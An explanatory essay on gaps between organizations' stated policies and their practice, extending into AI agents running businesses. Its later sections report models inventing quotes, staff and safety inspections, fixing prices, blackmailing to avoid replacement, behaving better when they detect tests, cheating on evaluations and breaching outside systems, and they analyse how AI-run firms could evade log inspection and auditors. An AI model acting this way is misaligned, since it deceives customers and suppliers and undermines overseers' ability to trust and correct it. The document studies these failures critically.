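A written policy can also reduce an organization's legal liability, whether or not anyone follows it. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, analysed a random sample of 1,024 US federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly deferred to structures such as grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies, and eventually inferred from their mere presence that the employer had not discriminated.

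Edelman and colleagues call the process behind this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organizations subject to a law help determine what counts as obeying it. A law against discrimination doesn't specify exactly what an employer must do, so employers set up procedures, which managers and lawyers come to regard as compliance. Employers' lawyers then present the procedures in court, and judges accept them as evidence.

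For example, a woman claims that her manager refused her a promotion because of her sex. The judge can't observe why the manager made the decision, but can read the company's evaluation form, which shows a higher score for another candidate. But the manager may have chosen that candidate before filling in the form. If the judge doesn't ask about this, the form will protect the company from a claim of the kind of discrimination it was supposed to prevent. Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer in this way when they ruled on things they could not observe and when the employee had little power.

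In a later study from the same data, *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman argue that this deference helps explain why employers have an advantage over employees in discrimination cases. They are concerned with judges who rely on a company's structures without meaningfully examining them. Some grievance procedures do work, and a judge who has checked that one works has good reason to take it into account.

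Court opinions are only a partial record of how disputes end, because many employees settle or never sue. The data also stop in 1999, so they can't show whether judges have since become more sceptical. But they do point to a practical reason for employers of that period to adopt policies symbolically. A company could expect some legal protection from merely having a written anti-harassment policy, and enforcing it would have cost extra. The federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 offered convicted companies a similar benefit for having an ethics programme.

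### Whether a professed standard makes exposure worse

Courts may count a written standard in an organization's favour, but customers may feel more deceived by a company that promised to behave better than others. Researchers can't easily tell from market data how much customers mind the hypocrisy itself. Suppose two toy makers sell toys containing lead. One has advertised that it tests every batch, and charges $22 for a toy that the other sells for $20. After the exposure, the first company may have to cut its price to $20, and would then lose $2 a toy more than the second even if customers disliked both equally. To isolate the effect of hypocrisy, researchers would need to compare companies that gained nothing from their promises, or run an experiment in which people judge the same misconduct with and without an earlier promise.

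Karpoff and colleagues' study of false accounts can't settle the question, because it compared companies by size, age, debt, research spending and other characteristics, but not by the standards they had publicly professed. Every listed company also promises accurate accounts, so the study had no comparison group without that promise. The findings do suggest that breaking a promise is expensive if other people have relied on it, so a code of conduct that no customer has read probably adds little to the cost of exposure.

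### Costs inside the organization

Some of the damage occurs inside the organization and can begin long before outsiders learn of the gap. Employees who know about a fraud can demand money to keep quiet, or take some for themselves. Dyck and colleagues mention Frank DiPascali, who worked for the investment fraudster Bernard Madoff. Madoff paid employees like him lavishly to keep them quiet, and they also stole from the firm.

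Hiding a problem can also lead to bad business decisions. The Japanese company Olympus hid a $730 million loss from 1990 for about 20 years with accounting tricks and poor acquisitions. The acquisitions alone cost it $300 million. After exposure, managers must spend time on the investigation, and the company may need new controls. Karpoff and colleagues count these expenses as part of lost reputation, although the company would have them even if every customer stayed.

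Dyck and colleagues estimate the cost of undetected fraud using a comparison by Messod Beneish, Charles Lee and Craig Nichols. Shares in companies whose accounts showed statistical signs of manipulation, such as a rapid rise in unpaid customer bills, returned 10.9 percentage points less per year than shares in companies whose accounts did not. The measure is rough because some of the suspicious companies will have been honest but badly run. If other suspicious companies became more truthful during the year, part of the low return may be the same correction of inflated prices that Karpoff and colleagues subtracted.

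An empty policy that breaks no law is less likely to lead to blackmail, but it may still do some harm. An employee who signs a code of conduct and then sees their manager ignore it has some reason to think the company's other rules are for show too. This could make it harder to enforce a rule the company cares about, such as a ban on taking bribes. Dismissals also cost money, as Wells Fargo presumably had to recruit and train replacements for many of the 5,300 people it fired over unauthorized accounts.

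### The expected cost of a gap

A company that thinks about exposure only in financial terms will multiply the loss by the chance that it happens. About a third of frauds at large US companies come to light, judging by what happened to Arthur Andersen's former clients. Dyck and colleagues take the loss from a detected fraud to be 25% of the company's market value, which is two thirds of Karpoff and colleagues' 38%. The expected loss is then

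0.33 × 25% = 8.25%

or $82.5 million for a company worth $1 billion. Including fines and settlements would raise it to about 9.5%. The correction of the inflated price should stay out of the sum, because the company was never really worth that much.

The 8% is also uncertain because its two inputs describe different groups of companies. The 25% comes from cases that federal authorities pursued, while the 0.33 comes mainly from companies that corrected their accounts, many of which never faced such a case. Between 1978 and 2002, there were about 40 federal cases for every 100 corrections. If only 40% of exposed companies lost 25% of their value and the rest lost nothing, the expected loss would be 3.3%. That estimate is too low, since investors also react to corrections that the authorities ignore, but the true figure could easily be well below 8%.

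Dyck and colleagues also count the cost of frauds that nobody discovers:

0.33 × 25% + 0.67 × 10.9% = 15.6%

They estimate that 10% of large companies are committing fraud in an average year, and conclude that fraud costs shareholders 1.6% of the value of all listed US companies annually, or $254 billion in 2004. This cost is probably too high, because a company loses the 25% once, when the fraud comes out, but they count the loss in every year that the fraud lasts. By their count, the 241 securities frauds in their data lasted nearly two years on average. Spreading the loss over that time would reduce the annual cost to about 1.2%.

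The cost of being exposed should be compared with the cost of real compliance. According to a survey that Dyck and colleagues cite, the average company spent $3.8 million a year complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, or $19.9 billion across 5,226 listed companies. By their figures, reducing the share of companies that commit fraud from 10% to 9% would save shareholders $25 billion, so the law would pay for itself even if it prevented only one fraud in ten, though they don't claim that it did.

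Controls are harder to justify for a smaller company. If the expected loss is $82.5 million, controls that cost $3.8 million a year are worth the money only if they reduce the chance of fraud by at least 4.6 percentage points. If the initial chance was 10%, they would have to prevent nearly half of all frauds. Including the hidden costs of fraud lowers the threshold to 2.4 points. A smaller company would probably also pay less than the average for compliance, since compliance costs rise with company size.

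For other kinds of gap, the expected loss can be tiny. The table compares three gaps at a company worth $1 billion. The chance of exposure for the environmental violation is borrowed from the fraud research, and both figures for the flexible-working policy are invented.

| Gap | Chance of exposure | Loss if exposed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accounts | 33% | 25% | $82.5 million |
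| Environmental violation | 33% | 1.69% | $5.6 million |
| Company ignores its own flexible-working policy | 5% | 0.5% | $250,000 |

If letting staff work flexibly would cost $1 million a year, the company saves money by not carrying out its policy. A higher chance of exposure would change this. If exposure were certain, the company would expect to lose $5 million and might do better to carry out the policy.

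But an empty policy can also raise a company's market value. US companies that announced incentive plans they never used gained about 2%, which would be $20 million for the $1 billion company in this example. A company that expected a similar gain would still benefit overall if exposure were certain, because exposure would cost it only $5 million. Better detection would not deter it unless exposure also became more expensive, for example because investors who bought shares because of the announcement could sue.

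These sums apply to shareholders, but managers make the decision. A chief executive who owns 1% of the $1 billion company bears only $825,000 of the $82.5 million expected loss from false accounts, and may earn more than that from a bonus based on inflated profits. Managers also risk personal penalties. The 585 federal cases named 2,381 individuals, and Karpoff and colleagues report in a companion study that the penalties were substantial. Managers usually face no such risk when the gap is lawful. Those who ignore the flexible-working policy keep any savings in their budgets, and if a newspaper finds out, shareholders bear most of the loss.

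## What AI agents report and what they do

In the organizations described so far, people wrote the policies, did the work and kept the records. An AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, can do all three. Since 2025, researchers have let such agents run small businesses, some simulated and some real. The trials produce a log of what the agent did and what it told people, often including the reasoning text the model produced before acting. Investigators of human managers rarely have a comparable record.

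### Simulated vending machines

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, runs a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are unreliable. Each model runs the simulation five times, and its score is the average result, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent starts with $500, and only its final bank balance counts, the Japanese technology site TechFeed reports. Its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximize that balance.

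Several AI models have deceived others in a business simulation without being told to. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, told one supplier that it was a loyal customer buying more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. According to the website Claude World, it had also bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with the supplier after getting a 40% price cut. It also quoted competitors' prices that didn't appear in the simulation. According to the business magazine Inc., it offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then reconsidered.

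In its review of the year, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes and put the savings at hundreds of dollars. An owner who read this review would have learned the truth about the refunds, but the customers would not have. The agent's internal record was accurate, and the mismatch was between its conduct and what it told outsiders.

Later models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with competitors, though less often, but had dropped its predecessors' other deceptive tactics. It also made less money. Its honesty may not explain the lower earnings, because at its highest setting the model had to compress its memory of earlier events more than twice as often as the previous version. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that a newer Claude model had again invented a competing quote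 to get a lower price. In Andon Labs' other simulations, the newer model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

In the Arena version, several models run competing machines and can email one another. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a July 2026 contest in which Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its competitors, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke one. Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 over six runs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

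Breaking more truces did not win the contest. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. The gap between the first two is small, and three models are too few to show whether deception raises a model's final balance.

Andon Labs could easily identify the false quotes because it had built the simulation and could search everything the agent had received. A real supplier who hears that a competitor charges less usually can't check. Human buyers also bluff in negotiations, so some of this conduct is ordinary commercial dishonesty. The refunds are a clearer failure because a customer with a faulty product has a claim to the money.

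### Real machines and real customers

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. When it published its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), it had seven machines, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. Company staff asked the agents questions whose answers the staff already knew, and some of the replies were false.

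One of the founders asked an agent to say who made sure its prices were fair. The agent, which ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, described a nonexistent pricing team with a procurement specialist and a compliance officer, and claimed that at least two members reviewed every price change. When the founder asked for names, the model's reasoning text included a warning against fabricating real names, followed by four invented names, which the agent sent him.

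The founder also asked for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. In its reasoning, the agent wrote that it did not have the file and could not guarantee that the link it was about to give was real. It then sent a link, an inspection date, a finding that all systems were within specifications, and a date for the next inspection.

Another agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, claimed to use a program that filled an Amazon shopping cart for a human to approve. When a founder asked whether it was lying, it said no and gave the program's name and inputs. After he threatened to shut it down, it promised only to stop using the program "to avoid confusion".

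Almost all the deception Andon Labs found in these machines consisted of inventing something to please the person asking. Andon Labs warns that deception is hard to distinguish from forgetfulness, because an agent may no longer have the right information in its working memory. Forgetfulness doesn't explain the inspection report well, since the agent acknowledged in its reasoning text that the file was missing.

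To find such cases without reading everything, the company uses other AI models to monitor the agents. These monitors process only short, overlapping stretches of the log and often can't determine whether a statement is true. To catch the false inspection report, a monitor would have needed evidence that no inspection had taken place. Staff therefore periodically review longer stretches of the log. They also read notes that the agents write after being told that nobody else can see the notes.

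In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with Andon Labs doing the physical work. Anthropic reports that for a time Claudius told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic says the agent had substantial problems with learning and memory, whereas a person who did the same might be accused of symbolic adoption.

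Claudius also kept a false internal record. After a day of claiming to be a human in a blue blazer, it wrote notes about a meeting that never happened, in which Anthropic's security staff explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke. The notes would have misled an owner who relied on them. By contrast, Opus 4.6 wrote frankly about the refunds when it reviewed its simulated year.

For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an AI agent named Seymour Cash. Its written rules required its approval for all financial decisions and a margin of at least 50% on every product. It refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, which would have made the manager look strict to an owner who tracked only discounts. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up all the income from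 a sale, not just part of it as a discount did.

Anthropic suggests that the manager shared Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. Procedures worked better than the manager did. Claudius gave more realistic quotes when its instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a customer, although customers paid more and waited longer.

### A shop with human employees

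In 2026, Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent running on a Claude model, $100,000 and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders said they were monitoring every interaction. Luna hired the staff, though Andon Labs formally employs them.

Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged training for months but took no contractual action, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. An employee at the shop confirmed the firing to the news site Pirate Wires.

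This is partial policy-practice decoupling, because the agent responded to the lateness but did not fully apply its policy. A human manager might do the same out of sympathy or to avoid a quarrel. Forgetting seems enough to explain Luna's behavior, since a reminder changed the outcome.

Luna's hiring raises a different problem, because the agent was candid with the owners about keeping information from applicants. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. When questioned, it said that putting this in the job listing would confuse candidates and probably deter good ones.

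The AI agent Luna's account of its own independence is hard to check. In *On Running a Real Business*, a text on the shop's website, Luna responds to a request for logs separating human decisions from its own by describing dozens of decisions a day, most made without human input. The Next Web claims that every important decision followed a human prompt. Both accounts probably go too far. Ordering greeting cards without approval does not make Luna independent, but it also interviewed and chose its staff.

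An agent's mistakes can be easier to notice when they involve physical goods. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes a café run by another Andon Labs agent, where the staff received 120 eggs although there was no stove. The baristas put the agent's strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. Nobody at the café would have noticed a false statement to a supplier in the same way.

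### Stated values and actual choices

Business trials cover a few models in unusual settings. Other researchers have compared what models say and do more systematically, by asking them about their values and then giving them a choice in which those values matter.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models how much they agreed with each of 56 values in situations that each paired one of 12 countries with one of 11 social topics. They then had the models choose between an action that fitted the value and one that went against it. The models' choices often did not match their stated values, and the gap varied considerably between models and situations.

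A model choosing between two actions is still giving a kind of answer, and the choice has no consequences for it. The mismatch may also be weak evidence of hidden aims. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares models' general principles with their decisions in particular cases, found that a small change in the format of a question could often reverse the decision. If a model's choice depends on the format, the gap is at least partly instability, though an owner still can't rely on the model's account of what it will do.

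Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) used more elaborate scenarios. In one, a model handles email at a fictional company and learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair. Some wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and sent the threat anyway, so a questionnaire about blackmail would probably not have predicted what they did. The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, which makes it a poor guide to how often models would resort to blackmail in an ordinary office.

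### Whether agents report wrongdoing

An agent with access to a company's files may come across misconduct by the people who operate it. Agrawal and colleagues staged such situations in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) and recorded whether the model contacted outsiders, such as a regulator, without the user's instruction or knowledge.

Reporting rates differed widely between model families. Models reported less often when their assigned task was more complex, and when they had more tools and a clearer routine for doing something else. They reported much more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally. Operators can therefore largely control how often models report. Unlike a human whistleblower, a model has no job to lose, but an operator who does not want reports can choose another model, give it more complex tasks or change a sentence in its instructions.

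Models may also report conduct that isn't wrong. When Anthropic introduced its testing tool Petri in 2025, it ran scenarios in which a company did something explicitly harmless, such as pouring clean water into the sea or putting sugar in sweets. Some models tried to report these acts too. A regulator who received many such reports would have reason to ignore reports from AI models, including accurate ones.

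There is less evidence on whether agents report each other. The agent Seymour Cash had the authority to stop another agent, Claudius, from giving money away, but usually approved it. In Andon Labs' Arena, the agents had a financial reason to join a price-fixing agreement and keep quiet about it. Neither trial was designed to measure reporting, so they show only that placing agents together does not by itself make them check each other.

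### Behaviour under test

All these results depend on models behaving in tests as they would elsewhere. The reasoning text of some models shows that they recognize tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, published a study of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. During an experimental OpenAI training run, signs that the model knew it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found that this awareness made models less likely to act covertly, and that removing it made them more likely to do so.

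Lynch and colleagues saw a large difference of the same kind. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that it was, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. Suppose that these rates hold for some model and never change. The rate that researchers measure then depends on how often the model recognizes the test:

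| Share of runs that the model takes for a test | Blackmail rate that researchers measure |
|---|---|
| 2% | 54% |
| 20.6% | 45% |
| 90% | 11% |

A developer could read the fall from 54% to 11% as progress, although the model would still use blackmail in 55% of the cases it believed were real. The calculation assumes that the model's stated belief causes the difference, but some runs may instead have contained details that made the model both more suspicious and more cautious. Reasoning text also shows a model's awareness only when the model states it.

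Tests can also make agents look worse than they would be in ordinary use. A model that thinks a vending simulation is a game may lie to suppliers, as a poker player bluffs, but behave better with real ones. According to Vending Times, an Andon Labs co-founder said it was unclear whether the models recognize that they are in an experiment. Customers of the real vending machines tried to trick the agents several times a day, which caused more failures than ordinary customers would have.

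Different tests can also give different impressions of the same model. Anthropic announced in July 2026 that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, and the account of the model breaking truces appeared within days, according to TechFeed. Both could be accurate, since a model may be honest with the person instructing it but dishonest with competitors.

Cheating on tests makes a model's abilities hard to measure. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. In June 2026, METR could not give a robust estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol because the figure depended on how it scored cheating. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 eight-hour tasks honestly and gets the required result on another 20 by cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 60%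 if it counts as success, so the scoring determines whether the estimate is below or above eight hours.

### Agents that entered outside systems

In several incidents in 2026, agents at AI laboratories went beyond their test or training environments and reached systems that belonged to others. The table covers incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| What the agents reached | Laboratory | Date of event | Who brought it to light | Date of disclosure |
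|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | OpenAI | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 16 July |
| Three organizations | Anthropic | From April | Anthropic | 30 July |
| US government websites, which agents probed | OpenAI | Summer | OpenAI | By 25 September |
| An outside chatbot | OpenAI | 20 September | OpenAI | By 25 September |

Agents from AI laboratories also entered the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Google disclosed a case of its own. Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September.

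Hugging Face made the attack public three days after it ended. OpenAI discovered after this announcement, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR investigated the agents' messages and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

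Anthropic's cases took longer to become public. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, so the earliest breach came at least three months before the disclosure. The dates don't show how much of that time passed before anyone noticed and how much Anthropic then took to decide to publish. OpenAI, which was already watching its agents closely, disclosed the September incident within five days.

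The table omits incidents that nobody discovered, so the true number of cases may be higher and the delays longer. The laboratories also keep unusually detailed logs and had strong reasons to search them after July. A company that only uses agents may lack both such logs and a strong reason to search them.

All these agents worked inside companies run by people, who chose the tasks, set up the environments and could stop the runs. Their conduct is therefore weak evidence of how a business would behave if agents made most of its decisions. A façade consists of policies, reports and records that look compliant to people while operations differ from them, so unauthorized action alone does not create one. An agent that breaks into a server and leaves an accurate log has broken a rule without hiding it. The invented safety inspection at Andon Labs did far less damage but comes closer to a façade,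 because a person who asked for proof of compliance received a document with dates and findings for an inspection that nobody had made.

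## Whether an AI-run firm could show people one thing and do another

An AI-run firm is a business in which AI agents make most operating decisions and produce most records. The closest well-documented example in late 2026 is probably the San Francisco shop that the AI agent Luna manages. It might qualify if every decision counted equally, but Andon Labs funds the shop, employs its staff and, by its founders' account, watches Luna more closely than ordinary shop owners would have time for. No well-documented business of any size yet runs this way and covers its costs from its own revenue.

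A façade could appear earlier than that, once agents do a piece of work and also write the records by which people judge it. This can happen in a single department of a company otherwise staffed by people, if agents both answer complaints and compile the complaint statistics.

### Concealment, drift and literal compliance

An AI-run online furniture shop might promise to refund faulty goods within 14 days. One agent handles the claims, and another writes a monthly report for the owner and the consumer regulator. The report could show 100% compliance while something is badly wrong. The cause could be deliberate concealment, drift or literal compliance.

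Concealment means that somebody wants the report to mislead. The claims agent has a profit target and finds that refusing refunds helps to meet it, so it refuses claims and marks them as "withdrawn by customer", which removes them from the count. The owner may have told it to do this, or it may have chosen the method itself. Agents in the vending trials did parts of this, such as inventing a safety inspection on request, but the trials did not show one keeping false books for months. Keeping false books is harder because a refused refund also affects the bank statement, the stock count and the customer's emails, and the false versions all have to agree. An agent that forgets its own attendance policy would probably make a mistake, though one with a better memory might not.

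Drift can create the same gap without any intent to deceive. In March, the claims agent starts holding claims above $500 in a separate queue until the customer sends photographs. The reporting agent hasn't been told about the new queue and keeps counting only the old one. Both agents would answer truthfully if the owner asked the right question. Crilly and colleagues found unplanned gaps in corporations run by people too. But a human bookkeeper might hear about the new queue over lunch, whereas an agent has only the information in its instructions, messages and memory. Extra layers of summary make this worse. If each layer passes on 95% of the problems it receives, about 77% get through five layers.

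With literal compliance, the records are accurate and nobody deceives anyone. The claims agent refunds every broken chair on time. But eleven of the refunds are for one model whose back leg snaps, and the shop keeps selling it because no rule requires the agent to look for patterns. Operations match the records, as they do when a wind farm earns carbon credits for turbines its developer would have built anyway, but an owner who takes the 100% as a sign that customers are safe is wrong.

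Human employees often make up for bad rules by ignoring them, as the workers in the Chinese phone factory did. A clerk would probably also have mentioned the chair by the fifth broken leg. A more obedient workforce does less of this. But telling an agent to look for patterns takes one sentence, which is much easier than getting forty clerks to do it.

The owner can sometimes tell drift from concealment by telling the reporting agent about the missing queue. If drift caused the error, the next report should be right. If the missing claims instead turn up under another harmless-sounding heading, the owner has reason to suspect concealment. This test doesn't help with literal compliance, which the owner can discover only from a figure outside the refund process, such as the number of customers who got hurt.

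### What human detectors would lose

An AI-run firm has few employees who could notice misconduct, and those few see less of what it does. The staff in Luna's shop can see what Luna orders but not what it tells suppliers. A human manager who wants false records may need someone to type them, and that person can refuse. Agents can also refuse or report, but experiments by Agrawal and colleagues suggest that whoever sets up an agent largely controls how often it reports.

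A reporter investigating an AI-run firm would lack sources like the employees who told the *Los Angeles Times* about Wells Fargo. The reporter could talk to customers, suppliers and perhaps the engineers who set up the agents, but none of them would have spent years inside the business. Short sellers would be less affected because they can work from published accounts, though the agents would write those too.

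Regulators and auditors depend heavily on documents, and convincing false documents used to take work. The technician at the metal-plating plant who skipped the Monday water tests would have had to invent months of plausible readings. An AI agent can write all 52 weeks in seconds, with realistic variation. In Gujarat, auditors' false reports were exposed because so many readings fell just under the limit. A program that copied the spread of genuine readings would avoid that pattern. Honest firms can produce complete records just as easily, so an inspector learns less from a complete file than before.

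Customers of an AI-run firm can still see how it treats them, but each sees only their own refund. If a customer's AI agent handles the claim, there may be no person on either side who reads the firm's reply.

### The Delve case

A scandal at a company run by people gives some idea of what happens when compliance documents become easy to produce. Delve, a US startup founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies get security certificates. Many of its customers want a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls, because large buyers often insist on one. According to Inc., Delve's selling point is AI agents that speed up collecting evidence and writing reports.

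In March 2026, an anonymous employee of a client company accused the startup Delve of faking compliance (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). None of the allegations has been proven. According to DeepDelver, Delve supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, gave every customer the same ten risks for its risk assessment, and let new customers publish a web page listing their security measures before doing any work. DeepDelver says their own company's page listed a penetration test (a simulated break-in), although the company had only run an automated scan. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions for them and that the audit firms signed without checking.

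The customers in this account were partly responsible. DeepDelver admits that the company adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. It had also negotiated the price down from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certificate included. If the account is true, the client's conduct was a fairly plain case of symbolic adoption.

The most specific evidence comes from a leaked spreadsheet of client reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an analysis that found nearly identical boilerplate, including the same grammatical errors, in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. All 259 Type II reports, which cover a period of operation, had word-for-word identical auditor conclusions, including the same missing word.

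Delve denies the accusations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, it says it gives customers a draft report to edit, but that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final version. It describes the minutes and policies as templates that customers must review and change, and says overlap between reports is normal because most companies follow the same standards.

That is a fair answer to part of the charge. Honest auditors also paste standard paragraphs, missing words included, so identical wording shows that the text had a common source but doesn't prove that nobody tested anything. Identical conclusions would be stronger evidence where the facts should have differed. If one honest audit in 20 finds a fault serious enough to change the conclusion, the chance that 259 in a row find none is about two in a million. But if only one in 100 does, the chance is 7%, and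 companies may well fix serious faults before the auditor finishes the report. The leak also covers only 494 SOC 2 reports, while Delve claims more than 1,700 customers.

The matter came to light through an email to a few hundred clients, not through an auditor or regulator. The email said that Delve had left the clients' audit reports in a publicly accessible spreadsheet and that the reports were fraudulent. Several clients then compared their experiences. Each had seen the ready-made forms for months but could not tell from its own report that hundreds of others contained the same sentences.

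The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the founders called the posts a cyberattack and a smear campaign, and that the startup programme Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. But UDLAP, a Mexican university, reports in a summary of TechCrunch's coverage that Delve dropped audit firms it considered substandard and offered customers free repeat audits, and that its chief executive admitted it "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards.

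Delve is also a defendant in a proposed class action in a federal court in Texas. According to ComplianceHub, the amended complaint of 5 April 2026 concerns a data breach at the recruiting startup Mercor. Attackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a software library whose maker had obtained its security certificates through Delve. The plaintiffs allege that those certificates were fabricated. Mercor was not a Delve customer. The complaint's figure of 494 fabricated reports matches the leaked spreadsheet, so the figure probably adds no independent evidence. No court had found any defendant liable when ComplianceHub wrote. In late May, *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) still described the allegations as unproven.

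Chio argues that buyers should ask whether a supplier does what its report claims, not whether it has a report. His company sells vendor-risk software, so he has a commercial interest in that advice, but it is hard to disagree with. It is not known how many other firms have similar problems. According to Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, such practices are probably not the norm, but there is no way to tell.

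The alleged scheme is relevant to AI-run firms because it would have needed so little technology. DeepDelver claims that the product contained hardly any AI, so templates would have been enough, though Delve disputes that the product lacked automation. Mistakes repeated from the templates were the main clue. An agent that rewrote each report around the customer's own staff, systems and dates would not leave that clue, so an investigator would have to check whether the board meetings took place.

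### Checks that work better on agents

AI agents also leave evidence that people don't, because a firm can store every message an agent receives, every tool it uses and often its reasoning text. The Wells Fargo inquiry had millions of documents but no such record of managers' thinking. A log is useful against concealment only if someone other than the agents stores it where the agents can't edit it.

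Someone also has to read the log. Suppose one entry in 1,000 shows the furniture shop's claims agent relabelling a refused refund. An inspector who reads 500 random entries has a 39% chance of seeing at least one, and one who reads 3,000 has a 95% chance. These figures assume the inspector recognizes the entry on sight. The entries behind a false safety report may look normal to anyone who doesn't know that the safety inspection never took place. Drift is even harder to detect, because every entry may be correct and the fault lies in what the reporting agent never received.

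Investigators can also rerun an AI agent to see whether it decides differently when an auditor is watching, whereas they can't return a human manager to the moment of a past decision. If the firm has kept the model, its instructions and the data, an investigator could submit the same 100 refund claims twice, once with a note that an auditor will read the file and once without. Chance would almost never produce a difference as large as 95 approvals with the note and 60 without it, so that result would show that the agent behaves differently when it expects an audit.

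An agent may recognize the exercise as a test and approve 95 both times. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often in runs where it concluded it was being tested. The firm's supplier may also have withdrawn the model. Questioning several copies separately is easy and catches inconsistent stories, but copies of one model share its blind spots, so agreement among ten copies is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent witnesses.

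The oldest checks may be the most reliable, because they don't depend on how well the firm's AI agents write. A bank keeps its own record of refunds, a real safety inspector sends an invoice, and a chimney's emissions can be measured regardless of what the firm logs. The owner of a vending machine with a false inspection report could check whether an inspector was paid.

A firm that sells only digital services leaves fewer traces outside its own records. Outside traces are also weaker evidence when the firm's trading partners use AI agents, because a supplier's agent might confirm whatever the buyer's agent asks it to. Auditors could instead check with the bank or count the stock.

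### How long a façade might stay hidden

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these changes could add up. Suppose that in a given year employees have a 6% chance of exposing a façade, the press 5%, regulators 4% and auditors 3%. Three employees who each had a 2% chance of speaking up would produce roughly that 6%. If all four detectors act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

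1 − 0.94 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97 = 17%

At that rate, half of all façades are detected within 3.8 years. Without employees, the yearly chance of detection falls to about 12% and the median time to detection rises to 5.7 years.

Independence is a poor assumption, because the press relies on employees for tips. Suppose that four out of five press exposures start with an employee's tip. The 6% for employees then already includes 4 of the press's 5 percentage points, and journalists find only 1% on their own. The combined chance of exposure is therefore below 17%, and removing the employees leaves a lower chance than the simple sum suggests.

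Inspecting logs, by contrast, makes detection more likely. If inspectors examine one firm in five each year and recognize half of the façades they see, a firm with a façade faces an additional 10% chance of detection each year.

| Who is looking | Chance of exposure per year | Median hidden life |
|---|---|---|
| All four, independent | 17% | 3.8 years |
| The same without employees | 12% | 5.7 years |
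| All four, with the press relying on tips | 13% | 4.8 years |
| The same without employees | 8% | 8.5 years |
| The same without employees, but with log inspection | 17% | 3.7 years |

In this example, a modest inspection programme makes up for the loss of both the employees and the reporters who depended on them. If inspectors looked at every firm every year, with the same skill, the median would fall to about 0.9 years.

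But the 10% is an average, and log inspection would probably fail repeatedly at the same firms. Suppose half the firms keep accurate logs, where inspection has a 20% chance of success each year, and half keep logs that the agents can edit, where it never succeeds. The median time to detection rises only slightly, to 4.1 years. But after ten years about 25% of the façades are still hidden, compared with 15% if every firm's logs were equally good, and most of these are at the firms with editable logs. A rule about who stores the logs could therefore matter more than additional inspectors.

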